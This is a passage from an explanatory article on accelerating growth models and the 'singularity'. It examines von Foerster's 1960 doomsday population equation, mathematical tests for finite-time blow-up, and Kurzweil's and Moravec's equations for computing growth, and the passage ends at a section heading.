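# Do evolution and knowledge approach a singularity? Accelerating growth models and Kurzweil's forecasts

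## What does it mean for growth to approach a singularity?

Accelerating growth models are equations for processes that speed up over time. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted such equations to world population, to the major steps of evolution and human history, and to the growth of knowledge. Their fitted curves rise to infinity at a date in the 21st century. A population equation from 1960 put that date at 13 November 2026, which has now passed. In a related forecast, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects "the Singularity" in 2045, although the growth he describes stays finite at every date.

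"Singularity" has several meanings that are often confused. In mathematics, it is a point at which a function grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. If the variable is time, the point is the singular date t*, when a growth curve becomes infinite. Writers on technology also use the word for a point beyond which prediction fails, and for a runaway improvement of machine intelligence. Neither of these requires an infinite quantity, so evidence for one meaning can be irrelevant to another.

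### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" came into discussions of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam, a fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage is thin for a founding text. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence, and he had told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that the first draft "was written in haste" (Ulam, 1957).

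"Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that it has no limit there, not even infinity. If von Neumann chose the phrase with care, it suggests unpredictability more than unbounded growth. His 1955 Fortune essay, *Can we survive technology*, also points away from infinite growth. In it, he argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached an absolute limit in geographical and political room, not in technological progress as such.

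The idea of an intelligence explosion has a separate origin, in the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could then do the same. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

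Good's premises imply that machines would keep improving, but they allow very different rates of progress. If each machine is better than its predecessor by the same percentage and takes just as long to design, growth is exponential. If each design instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If each improvement is much smaller than the last, progress levels off. Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* considers what the feedback loop must include. It distinguishes a runaway driven by better software alone from one that also needs better chip technology, and from one that needs more chip production as well.

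The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied von Neumann's word to Good's idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called its arrival a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had felt this before others, as a wall across the future that they could not extrapolate past. Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to have had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part of the singularity.

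Vinge describes "an exponential runaway", but exponential growth has no singularity in the strict sense. This does not seem to have bothered him. In a later reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Robin Hanson quotes in *Singularity*, he called near-vertical growth "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separates three schools of thought about the singularity: accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's failure of prediction) and the intelligence explosion. He argues that their modest versions support each other while their strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends a smooth technology curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, makes a prediction that a strict event horizon rules out. They also assume that the new minds will not speed up progress. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of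 technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of the term, including infinite progress in finite time. Few people, if any, find that meaning plausible, but Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

The complaint is fair as far as Good and Vinge go. The philosopher David Thorstad, for instance, describes the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. But a curve that fits population or evolution and runs to infinity in the 2020s is not, by itself, evidence that anyone will build a superintelligent machine. Some of the people who fit such curves expect nearly the opposite of what Vinge did. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, read the singular date as an inflection point, after which the pace of global evolution slows.

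### Four laws of growth

We can determine mathematically which growth curves become infinite. Four growth laws recur in this debate. In the table, x is the growing quantity, x₀ is its value at time zero, t is time, and the other letters are positive constants.

| Growth law | Differential equation | Solution | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $dx/dt = rx$ | $x = x_0e^{rt}$ | Constant: $\ln 2/r$ |
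| Double exponential | $dx/dt = r_0e^{kt}x$ | $x = x_0\exp[(r_0/k)(e^{kt}-1)]$ | Keeps shrinking, but too slowly to bring infinity within a finite time |
| Hyperbolic | $dx/dt = x^2/C$ | $x = C/(t^*-t)$ | Half the time left until $t^*$ |
| Logistic | $dx/dt = rx(1-x/K)$ | $x = K/(1+be^{-rt})$ | Lengthens; no further doubling once $x$ reaches $K/2$ |

They are easiest to compare by their percentage growth rate, dx/dt divided by x. This rate is constant under exponential growth and rises exponentially with time under double exponential growth. It equals x/C under hyperbolic growth, so it doubles whenever x doubles. Under logistic growth, it starts near r and falls to zero as x nears the ceiling K. The logistic curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

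The physicist Richard Jones applies this to technology in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* (Soft Machines). Engineers who make a device 20% better every year produce exponential growth as long as they keep hitting that target, and an exponential has no singularity. A singularity requires the percentage rate itself to keep rising. Even that isn't sufficient, because double exponential growth has a rising rate but stays finite at any finite time.

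An example makes the difference visible. Take a quantity that grows hyperbolically and has 128 years left until its singular date. It doubles in the first 64 years, which leaves 64. The next doubling takes 32 years, and the ones after that take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. After seven doublings 127 years have gone by, the quantity is 128 times its original size, and one year is left. The eighth doubling takes six months and the ninth takes three. However many doublings have happened, there is always room for another that uses up half of what remains, and so infinitely many fit into 128 years:

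$$64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + \cdots = 128.$$

If a quantity grows exponentially and its first doubling also takes 64 years, its second takes 64 years too, so at year 128 it is four times its starting value.

The double exponential is the more instructive alternative to the hyperbola. With suitable constants, its first two doublings take exactly 64 and 32 years, like the hyperbola's, so an observer with data for only those doublings could easily mistake one for the other. The third doubling then takes about 21.5 years where the hyperbola needs 16, and the fourth about 16 where the hyperbola needs 8. At year 128, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, the double exponential has reached about twelve times its starting value.

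The reason is how fast the doubling times shrink. In the hyperbolic case, each is half the one before, so their sum is finite. In the double exponential case, they eventually shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, in units of 1/k years. That series has no finite sum, so growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, even though the doubling times become arbitrarily short.

### The finite-time test

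There is a general test which makes it unnecessary to solve the equation first. Suppose the growth of x depends only on its present size, dx/dt = f(x), with f positive. Turn the equation around: to grow by a small amount dx takes a time dx/f(x). Adding up these times from the starting value to infinity gives the total time T that x needs to become infinite:

$$T = \int_{x_0}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{f(x)}.$$

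x becomes infinite, at time T, if and only if the integral is finite. Cook (2024), in *Blow up in finite time*, warns that a computer program that solves such equations step by step may return an ordinary but meaningless finite number for a date after the singularity.

Exponential growth has f(x) = x, leaving out the constant. The time needed to grow from x₀ to X is ln X − ln x₀, which increases without limit as X does. Each tenfold rise takes the same amount of time, and reaching infinity would take infinitely many of them, so exponential growth fails the test.

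Now raise the exponent slightly, to f(x) = x^(1+e), where e is any positive number. The integral is

$$\int_{x_0}^{\infty}x^{-(1+e)}dx = \frac{1}{e\,x_0^{e}},$$

which is finite however small e is. Hyperbolic growth is the case e = 1, but e = 0.001 also gives a singularity. Exponential growth sits exactly on the boundary, and the slightest feedback of this form beyond it is enough.

The time left before the singularity depends on e and the present growth rate. Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, work out the same case with a constant in front of the power. Their result simplifies to T = 1/(eg), where g is the present annual growth rate written as a fraction. At 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away if e = 1, 500 years away if e = 0.1 and 5,000 years away if e = 0.01. With e = 0.01, the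 growth rate would rise from 2% to only 2.04% after a century, and the quantity would be 7.5 times its original size, compared with 7.4 times under pure exponential growth. Hardly any historical series is accurate enough to tell these apart. Finding that an equation "has a singularity" is therefore of little use without an estimate of the exponent and its error.

Ceballos-Lira and colleagues extend the simple test to equations in which the conditions for growth change with time. These have the form dx/dt = a(t)b(x), where a(t) represents the changing conditions. There is a singularity only if the integral of a(t) over all future time is larger than the integral of dx/b(x) out to infinity. Double exponential growth therefore has no singularity, because b(x) = x and the integral of dx/x is infinite. An outside influence that raises the percentage growth rate every year, however steeply, cannot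 make x infinite in finite time as long as the rate stays finite at every date.

The extended test also shows that a slight weakening of the feedback can prevent a singularity. If the feedback in the hyperbola with 128 years left weakens by 1% a year, the total of a(t) is 100 years' worth of full-strength feedback, less than the 128 that the singularity requires. The quantity then levels off at about 4.6 times its starting value. If the feedback weakens by only half a percent a year, the singularity still occurs, but after about 204 years.

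Physicists commonly take infinities in their equations as a sign that the theory has left something out. Jones gives the example of Sam Edwards's theory of polymers, which treats a long molecule as a thread that wiggles at every scale. The theory produces infinities because it ignores the fact that real molecules consist of atoms and stop wiggling at that size, yet it works very well at larger scales. Sandberg similarly holds that an equation with a singularity can describe growth well for a long time before it leaves the range where it applies. On this reading, something the equation omits has to take over before the date t*, and the equation cannot be used to predict what that will be.

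### How to read logarithmic plots

Much of the evidence about accelerating growth comes in plots with logarithmic scales, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A semi-logarithmic plot has a logarithmic scale on the vertical axis and a linear time scale on the horizontal axis. Exponential growth appears there as a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate. Logistic growth starts as nearly the same straight line and then flattens, so data that stop early can fit both. Double exponential and hyperbolic growth both curve upward. The hyperbola would become vertical at t*, but the data end before then, so an upward curve alone is not enough to tell which of the two it is.

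A double-logarithmic plot has logarithmic scales on both axes. A logarithmic time axis needs a date to count from, so researchers usually plot the number of years before some chosen date. If that date is t*, hyperbolic growth becomes a straight line with slope −1, since halving the time left doubles the quantity. Growth of the form x^(1+e) also gives a straight line, with slope −1/e. Exponential, double exponential and logistic curves all flatten out as they approach the chosen date, because the last stretches of the axis cover a year, then a month, then a few days, and these quantities barely change over such short times.

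Moving t* 20 years later makes no visible difference to where an event from a billion years ago falls on the plot, but an event that was 20 years before the old date is now 40 years before the new one. The estimate of t* therefore depends almost entirely on the last few points, and a straight line through billions of years of history is weak evidence about it. Logarithmic scales also make misfits look small. On an axis that covers nine powers of ten, a point that is wrong by a factor of two is only about 3% of the axis length from the line.

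A simpler check for hyperbolic growth is to plot 1/x against time, which requires no logarithms and no date chosen in advance. Because 1/x = (t* − t)/C, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero at t*. If growth drops below the hyperbolic path, the points bend away from the line before they reach zero.

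## Why did a 1960 equation predict infinite population in 2026?

The 1960 equation rests on the assumption that a population's percentage growth rate rises with its size. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted it to two thousand years of population estimates and found that the curve becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. His background matters for judging how seriously they meant the date.

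### From coalitions to infinity

The derivation starts from the textbook account of population growth. If each person has on average γ children a year and the yearly risk of death is θ, a population of N people changes at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN, \qquad a = \gamma - \theta.$$

With a constant a, this is exponential growth. Biologists usually let a fall as the population grows, since more animals compete for the same food and space. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁N, gives the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes but predicted human population poorly. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how Raymond Pearl and others announced a series of limits on world population, which kept growing past each one.

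Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people differ from fruit flies because they communicate. Creatures that can't do so are stuck in something close to a zero-sum game with each other. Creatures that can will form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. Each additional member may then make the coalition more effective at removing hazards and improving living conditions. So net growth per head should rise with numbers, and they tried a simple form for this:

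$$a = a_0N^{1/k},$$

where the data would determine a₀ and k. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0N^{1+1/k}.$$

To solve it, divide both sides by the power of N and integrate. The result is

$$kN^{-1/k} = a_0(t^*-t),$$

where t* absorbs the constant of integration. Solving for N gives the doomsday equation:

$$N = \frac{K}{(t^*-t)^k}, \qquad K = \left(\frac{k}{a_0}\right)^k.$$

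Here K is a fitted constant, not a logistic ceiling. If k is exactly 1, the curve is an ordinary hyperbola.

For any finite positive k, the exponent 1 + 1/k is larger than 1, so by the finite-time test the model produces a singularity. Population estimates could therefore determine only the date of the singularity and how steeply the curve approached it.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" tentatively called the dependence of the growth rate a on population N "weak". Smith and Moore, in teaching material for the Mathematical Association of America, ask students whether the dependence turned out to be small. The fitted k was almost exactly 1, which makes the dependence strong: the percentage growth rate roughly doubles whenever the population doubles.

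### The fit and its error bar

A search of the literature gave the authors 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They dropped estimates that seemed to be copied from one another, and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. A least-squares fit, which picks the constants that make the squared deviations as small as possible, then gave

$$t^* = 2026.87 \pm 5.50,$$

$$K = (1.79 \pm 0.14)\times10^{11}, \qquad k = 0.990 \pm 0.009.$$

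The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%.

The date 2026.87 falls on about 13 November, but the error bar runs from 2021 to 2032, so the day of the week is meaningless. In 1960 the New York Times reported that von Foerster had searched the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to a Science news report relayed in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). It was also his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

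Even the eleven-year range is too narrow, because it assumes the equation is right. A change in the date can also be partly offset by a change in the exponent. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the constants themselves, suggests that a singular date of about 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. That fit is judged by eye, not tested statistically, but it moves the date by seven decades.

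The authors were more confident than this. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They argued that the 1960 prediction should be good to about ten years, since it went only 4% beyond the last observation. But that 4% measures calendar time. Under the formula, population doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

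They also ran the curve backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which isn't absurd, but it puts the first human 200 billion years in the past, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back.

### The objections of 1961 and 1962

Demographers were annoyed, and Science printed several rounds of letters. Ansley Coale, a leading demographer of the time, wrote in 1961 under the title "Population Density and Growth", and von Foerster and his colleagues replied at length under the same title. The two sides disagreed about method as well as the forecast. Demographers project births and deaths separately and study what drives each. Von Foerster's group treated people's ability to communicate, and so to enlarge their resources, as a cause of growth that the demographers' method leaves out.

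One objection was that a population can't double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. This is correct but barely weakens the forecast, because the formula doesn't require such fast doubling until the spring of 2025. Birth and death rates set a much earlier limit. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. At that rate, the population would have grown by 3.5% a year even if nobody had died, and the formula requires faster growth than that from 1998 onwards. Falling death rates alone couldn't have kept the population on the curve until 2026, so birth rates would have had to rise without limit.

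The public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as quoted on Slashdot. The authors replied with another letter about the difference between projections and forecasts.

Von Foerster mistook one of the responses that Science sent him for an attack, according to papers of his that the historian MacEachern (2026) examined in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. He wrote a withering rebuttal, learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke, and had to revise his answer before it went to print.

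### What happened to the curve

Dorn's record did not happen. The table compares the formula's results with the United Nations' 2024 estimates of world population, both in billions. The last column shows how long the next doubling should take according to the formula.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Next doubling (years) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 33.7 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 28.6 |
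| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 23.6 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 13.5 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.5 |

The doubling times follow from asking when N reaches twice its present value, which gives

$$\Delta t_2 = (1-2^{-1/k})(t^*-t) = 0.503\,(t^*-t).$$

Von Foerster and colleagues print 0.445 instead of 0.503. This must be a slip, since their own general formula gives 0.503 for k = 0.990. The printed number would make the doubling time in 1960 30 years, the figure given in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). But after 30 years the curve reaches only 1.8 times its 1960 value, and it doesn't double until late 1993. The real population took just under 40 years to double.

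For three decades the world had more people than the doomsday equation predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* collects follow-ups to the equation, including a 1975 letter to Science on whether doomsday was on target and his own from 1987, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday date, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The curve overtook the actual population at about that time. By 2005, the world had about 6.5 billion people, according to Dahl's *Population Equation* (2005), while the formula gives 8.4 billion.

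The growth rates had diverged much earlier. Real growth peaked in the 1960s, the decade the paper came out, at about 2% a year in the table, compared with 1.6% in the formula. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9%. The formula then required 2.4% in the 1980s and 3.1% in the 1990s, but the population grew by 1.8% and 1.5%. Because the population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, the slowdown did not show in the total for some twenty years. Someone who checked only the total in 1987 would have called the forecast a success, although the acceleration it depended on had already stopped.

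When the date came, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to United Nations data cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The forecast's margin of error doesn't explain the gap. Even if the singularity is moved to 2032, the end of the range, and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

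### Did they mean it?

In an October 2026 retrospective for Science, the economist Javier Birchenall calls the failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". In the years before 1960, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates in much of the world while birth rates stayed high, so the gap between the two was unusually wide. Those years were the last data points before the predicted date, so they strongly influenced where the fit put it.

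Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him. According to Rocha, von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026. He wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it.

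The last part of the paper supports much of this. The authors propose a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level. A constant population needs a = 0, so births must equal deaths. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The subtitle's prediction that population will approach infinity is also conditional on population growing as it has for two millennia. Time magazine reported such conditions in 1960, including a cooperative world society and unlimited food.

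But the paper is more than a satire on extrapolation. Its authors wrote "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, which is long enough to reach 2026. They also put an error bar on the date and defended the work in several letters. MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and finds that he never let on that he was joking. The authors were most likely joking about infinity and the Friday, but serious about the curve and the need for birth control.

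Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does not, but the discussion does consider smaller families, as something society would have to bring about through laws or heavy taxes, and with extraordinary difficulty. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate did fall to roughly half its 1960 level, the cut the authors had asked for. This happened without a worldwide peoplo-stat. Population has kept growing because death rates also fell and many young people had yet to have children.

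That fall in births also undermines the reasoning behind the equation. The 1960 paper used net growth per head as a rough measure of living standards, so a larger and better connected humanity should have grown faster. Humanity has become both since the 1970s, but its growth rate has dropped, so any link between population size and growth before 1960 was not a general law about populations that communicate.

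Although the prediction failed, world population did grow at an accelerating rate, and a hyperbola describes the last few centuries before 1960 much better than an exponential does. The fit gets worse further back. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, while most later estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. *Global population*, a re-analysis of estimates up to 2023, also finds that growth was uneven, with breaks at the start of the Neolithic, the fall of the Roman Empire and other times that a single smooth curve does not capture.

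A good fit also does not show that coalitions caused the growth. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) derive the same formula as one limit of a more general equation from the physics of disordered systems, with exponential and logistic growth as other limits. Since 1960, economists have built models in which population affects its own growth through technology and output, and these models can be tested against more than population data.

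## What does Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns say?

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage provides the tools for the next. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and means the law to cover both. This makes it much broader than the doomsday equation, which described only human population. He introduced the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and set it out point by point in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001).

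The argument has two feedback loops. In the first, better methods help produce still better ones. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper, and now design them on computers. In the second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, which speeds up its improvement. Kurzweil expects the first loop to produce exponential growth and the second to make the growth rate rise exponentially.

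Kurzweil is less clear about what grows. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004), he writes that evolution increases "order", by which he means information that fits a purpose. Doubling the size of a file of radiation readings from space adds data but no order, whereas a simpler theory can add order with less data. He gives no unit for order, so nobody can plot it, but people can test the growth of the "returns", such as the speed or cost of computing.

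### How S-curves add up

Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, like logistic growth, and that a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit. Critics often object that exponential trends run out of resources, as when rabbits reach Australia, multiply and then exhaust their food, and Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors already had a niche in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in computing since the 1890 US census, with integrated circuits as the fifth. In 2001, he expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to come next.

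But a chain of S-curves need not add up to an exponential, so the law also needs a claim about how quickly new technologies take over. Suppose each one improves computing a thousandfold before it levels off. If a new one takes over every 20 years, the overall trend is exponential. If the first period lasts 20 years and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many fit into 200 years and the trend runs to infinity. If each is 10% longer, the growth rate falls.

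Kurzweil claims that the paradigm shift rate, his measure of the overall pace of technical progress, doubles every decade. He concludes that progress in the 21st century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. This figure matches a calculation that counts each decade at its final rate: ten years at double the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000 years, and the rate stays finite in both cases.

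*The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) gives a narrower version of the law, in which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This version leaves out the second level of exponential growth, and the book's main chart shows roughly ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil now says that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, whereas in *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) he said it doubled about every year.

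### The equations

The fullest mathematical version is an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), under the title *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

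$$V=c_1W,\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}=c_2V.$$

Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially, and V with it. This is the first feedback loop.

For the second loop, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

$$N=c_3e^{c_4t},\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}=c_2NV=c_1c_2c_3e^{c_4t}W.$$

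Dividing by W and integrating gives

$$W=W_0\exp\left(\frac{c_1c_2c_3}{c_4}e^{c_4t}\right),$$

where W₀ is a constant. This has the form exp(Ae^{gt}), a double exponential, and it is finite at every date.

The solution that people usually quote comes from the 2001 essay and is wrong. The equation there is the same, but Kurzweil solves it as

$$V=C_a\left(C_b^{C_ct}\right)^{C_dt}.$$

This expression equals a constant times exp(kt²), because raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents. Kurzweil mistakenly calls it a double exponential. Its percentage growth rate is 2kt, which rises in a straight line. The rate doubles between year 50 and year 100, then reaches three times its year-50 value in year 150 and four times in year 200. Under double exponential growth with the same initial doubling, it would reach four and eight times. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution. The error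 doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, since both functions are finite at every date.

Kurzweil's forecasts don't use either solution directly. He fits a formula to the calculations per second that $1,000 bought in the 20th century, S:

$$\log_{10}S=6\times3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}-11.$$

This is a true double exponential, rising from one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 to about 2.5 billion per second in 2000.

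 The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000.

However, the fitted formula does not agree well with the model. In the model, the percentage growth rate of V is c₁c₂N, so it should rise in proportion to spending, but in the formula it rises only 3.4-fold per century. Spending on computing has grown much faster than that, and Kurzweil expected it to rise from about $100 billion a year to $1 trillion by 2030, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Under the model, a tenfold rise in spending should cut a doubling time of one year to about five weeks, but the formula gives a doubling time of ten months in 2030. Extra spending must therefore produce much less progress than the model's equations assume.

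### What if knowledge counts for more?

Kurzweil calls the assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit design doubles computing power and a better algorithm doubles it again, the two quadruple it. Taken literally, this means that V grows exponentially with W, which completely changes the forecast.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked this out in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), which uses the same letters V and W. Moravec sets V = exp(W) and leaves out the constants. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers do all the work, dW/dt = V, and the solution is

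$$V=-\frac{1}{t},$$

where t is negative and rises towards zero. This is exactly a hyperbola, and it becomes infinite at t = 0.

He thought it most realistic that people keep working steadily while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives

$$V=\frac{1}{e^{-t}-1}.$$

Long before t = 0, this curve is almost exponential, and close to t = 0 it is almost a hyperbola. If computing power doubles every year at first, then four years and four months before the curve becomes infinite, it is still only 5% above the original exponential trend. A long record of steady exponential growth would therefore not be evidence against this model.

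Moravec himself thought V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of it may take more computation. But he still got a singularity when he weakened the assumption to V = exp(√W), and even to V = W². He did not get one with V = W, Kurzweil's assumption. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he found that any power of W above 1 gives a singularity, as the finite-time test also shows. Multiplying W by a logarithm gives a double exponential without a singularity, but squaring the logarithmic factor gives a singularity again.

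| Computing power | Growth of knowledge | Solution | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V=W$ | $dW/dt=V$ | $W=e^t$ | No |
| $V=W(1+\ln W)$ | $dW/dt=V$ | $W=\exp(e^t-1)$ | No |
| $V=W(1+\ln W)^2$ | $dW/dt=V$ | $W=\exp[t/(1-t)]$ | Yes, at $t=1$ |
| $V=W^2$ | $dW/dt=1+V$ | $W=\tan t$ | Yes, at $t=\pi/2$ |
| $V=e^W$ | $dW/dt=V$ | $V=-1/t$ | Yes, at $t=0$ |

Moravec gets V = W² by assuming that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. In Kurzweil's terms, N is then proportional to W. Kurzweil's description of the second feedback loop is similar, because he says people spend more on computing *as it becomes more effective*. But in his equations, N depends only on time. If spending instead rose in proportion to knowledge, or even to a small power of it, the model would have a singularity.

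In the appendix, Kurzweil considers several such equations, including dW/dt = W², and acknowledges that their solutions become infinite. He rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data match a double exponential. He also proposes a mechanism for double-exponential growth. He argues that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, since the Internet does not become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. This leads to dW/dt = W + W ln W, the second row of the table. (He gives the solution as exp(e^t), which is too large by a factor of e.) But if the value to each user grew by just 7% with every doubling, it would follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.1, and the model would again have a singularity.

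Finite resources are a good reason to doubt both that growth will reach infinity and that it will stay double exponential. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 will buy about 10⁵⁸ calculations per second in 2100, or 10³² times his estimate for all human brains together. A limit on matter and energy would end growth along either curve at some point, so it isn't evidence about which one describes growth before then.

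### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil's equation never becomes infinite, so it doesn't give a date for a singularity. He chose 2045 by comparing machines with people. In the 2005 questions and answers, he wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation from Kurzweil's book. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and humanity, rounded up to ten billion people, at 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, it would then buy a billion times that amount.

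The same method gives a much earlier date for a lower threshold. In the early 2030s, $1,000 should buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so spending $1 trillion a year would add computing capacity equal to that of all human brains each year. Kurzweil doesn't count this as the Singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why disruption should come when machine capacity exceeds humanity's a billionfold rather than when the two are equal, though the higher threshold might make some sense as an upper bound on the date.

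The calculation is not very sensitive to smaller changes. The appendix's formula reaches 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2049, not 2045. For 2045, it gives 24 million times human intelligence at the same spending, instead of a billion. This difference amounts to only four years because by then the formula has computing power growing tenfold every 2.3 years. Similarly, simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second by Kurzweil's estimate, a thousand times his usual figure. This would delay a $1,000 machine with the capacity of one brain from 2023 to about 2031. Even big errors about the brain would therefore change his dates relatively little, provided that computing power grows as he projects.

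Kurzweil's forecasts are more exposed to errors about software. He accepts that hardware alone is not enough, and expects researchers to learn the brain's methods in time by reverse-engineering it. He argues that the resolution of brain scans doubles every year and that working models soon follow the data. AI Impacts objects that he never derives a date for the software from this, so it isn't clear that the software would arrive together with the hardware. The argument also has two smaller gaps. He compares the human total with one year's production of computers instead of all computers in use, and some advantages of machines, such as accuracy, don't make them better overall.

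Kurzweil's description of 2045 has also changed. In a later statement in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, humans multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In the 2024 book, they extend their minds "many millions-fold". The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of that book, calls the Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". The date has stayed at 2045, but the predicted gain in intelligence has fallen, perhaps a hundredfold, which would matter little on a curve this steep. The shift from what machines can do to what people merged with them can do matters more, because it adds a forecast about connecting brains to computers that can't be derived from any trend in computing power.

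### How Kurzweil's curve differs from a hyperbola

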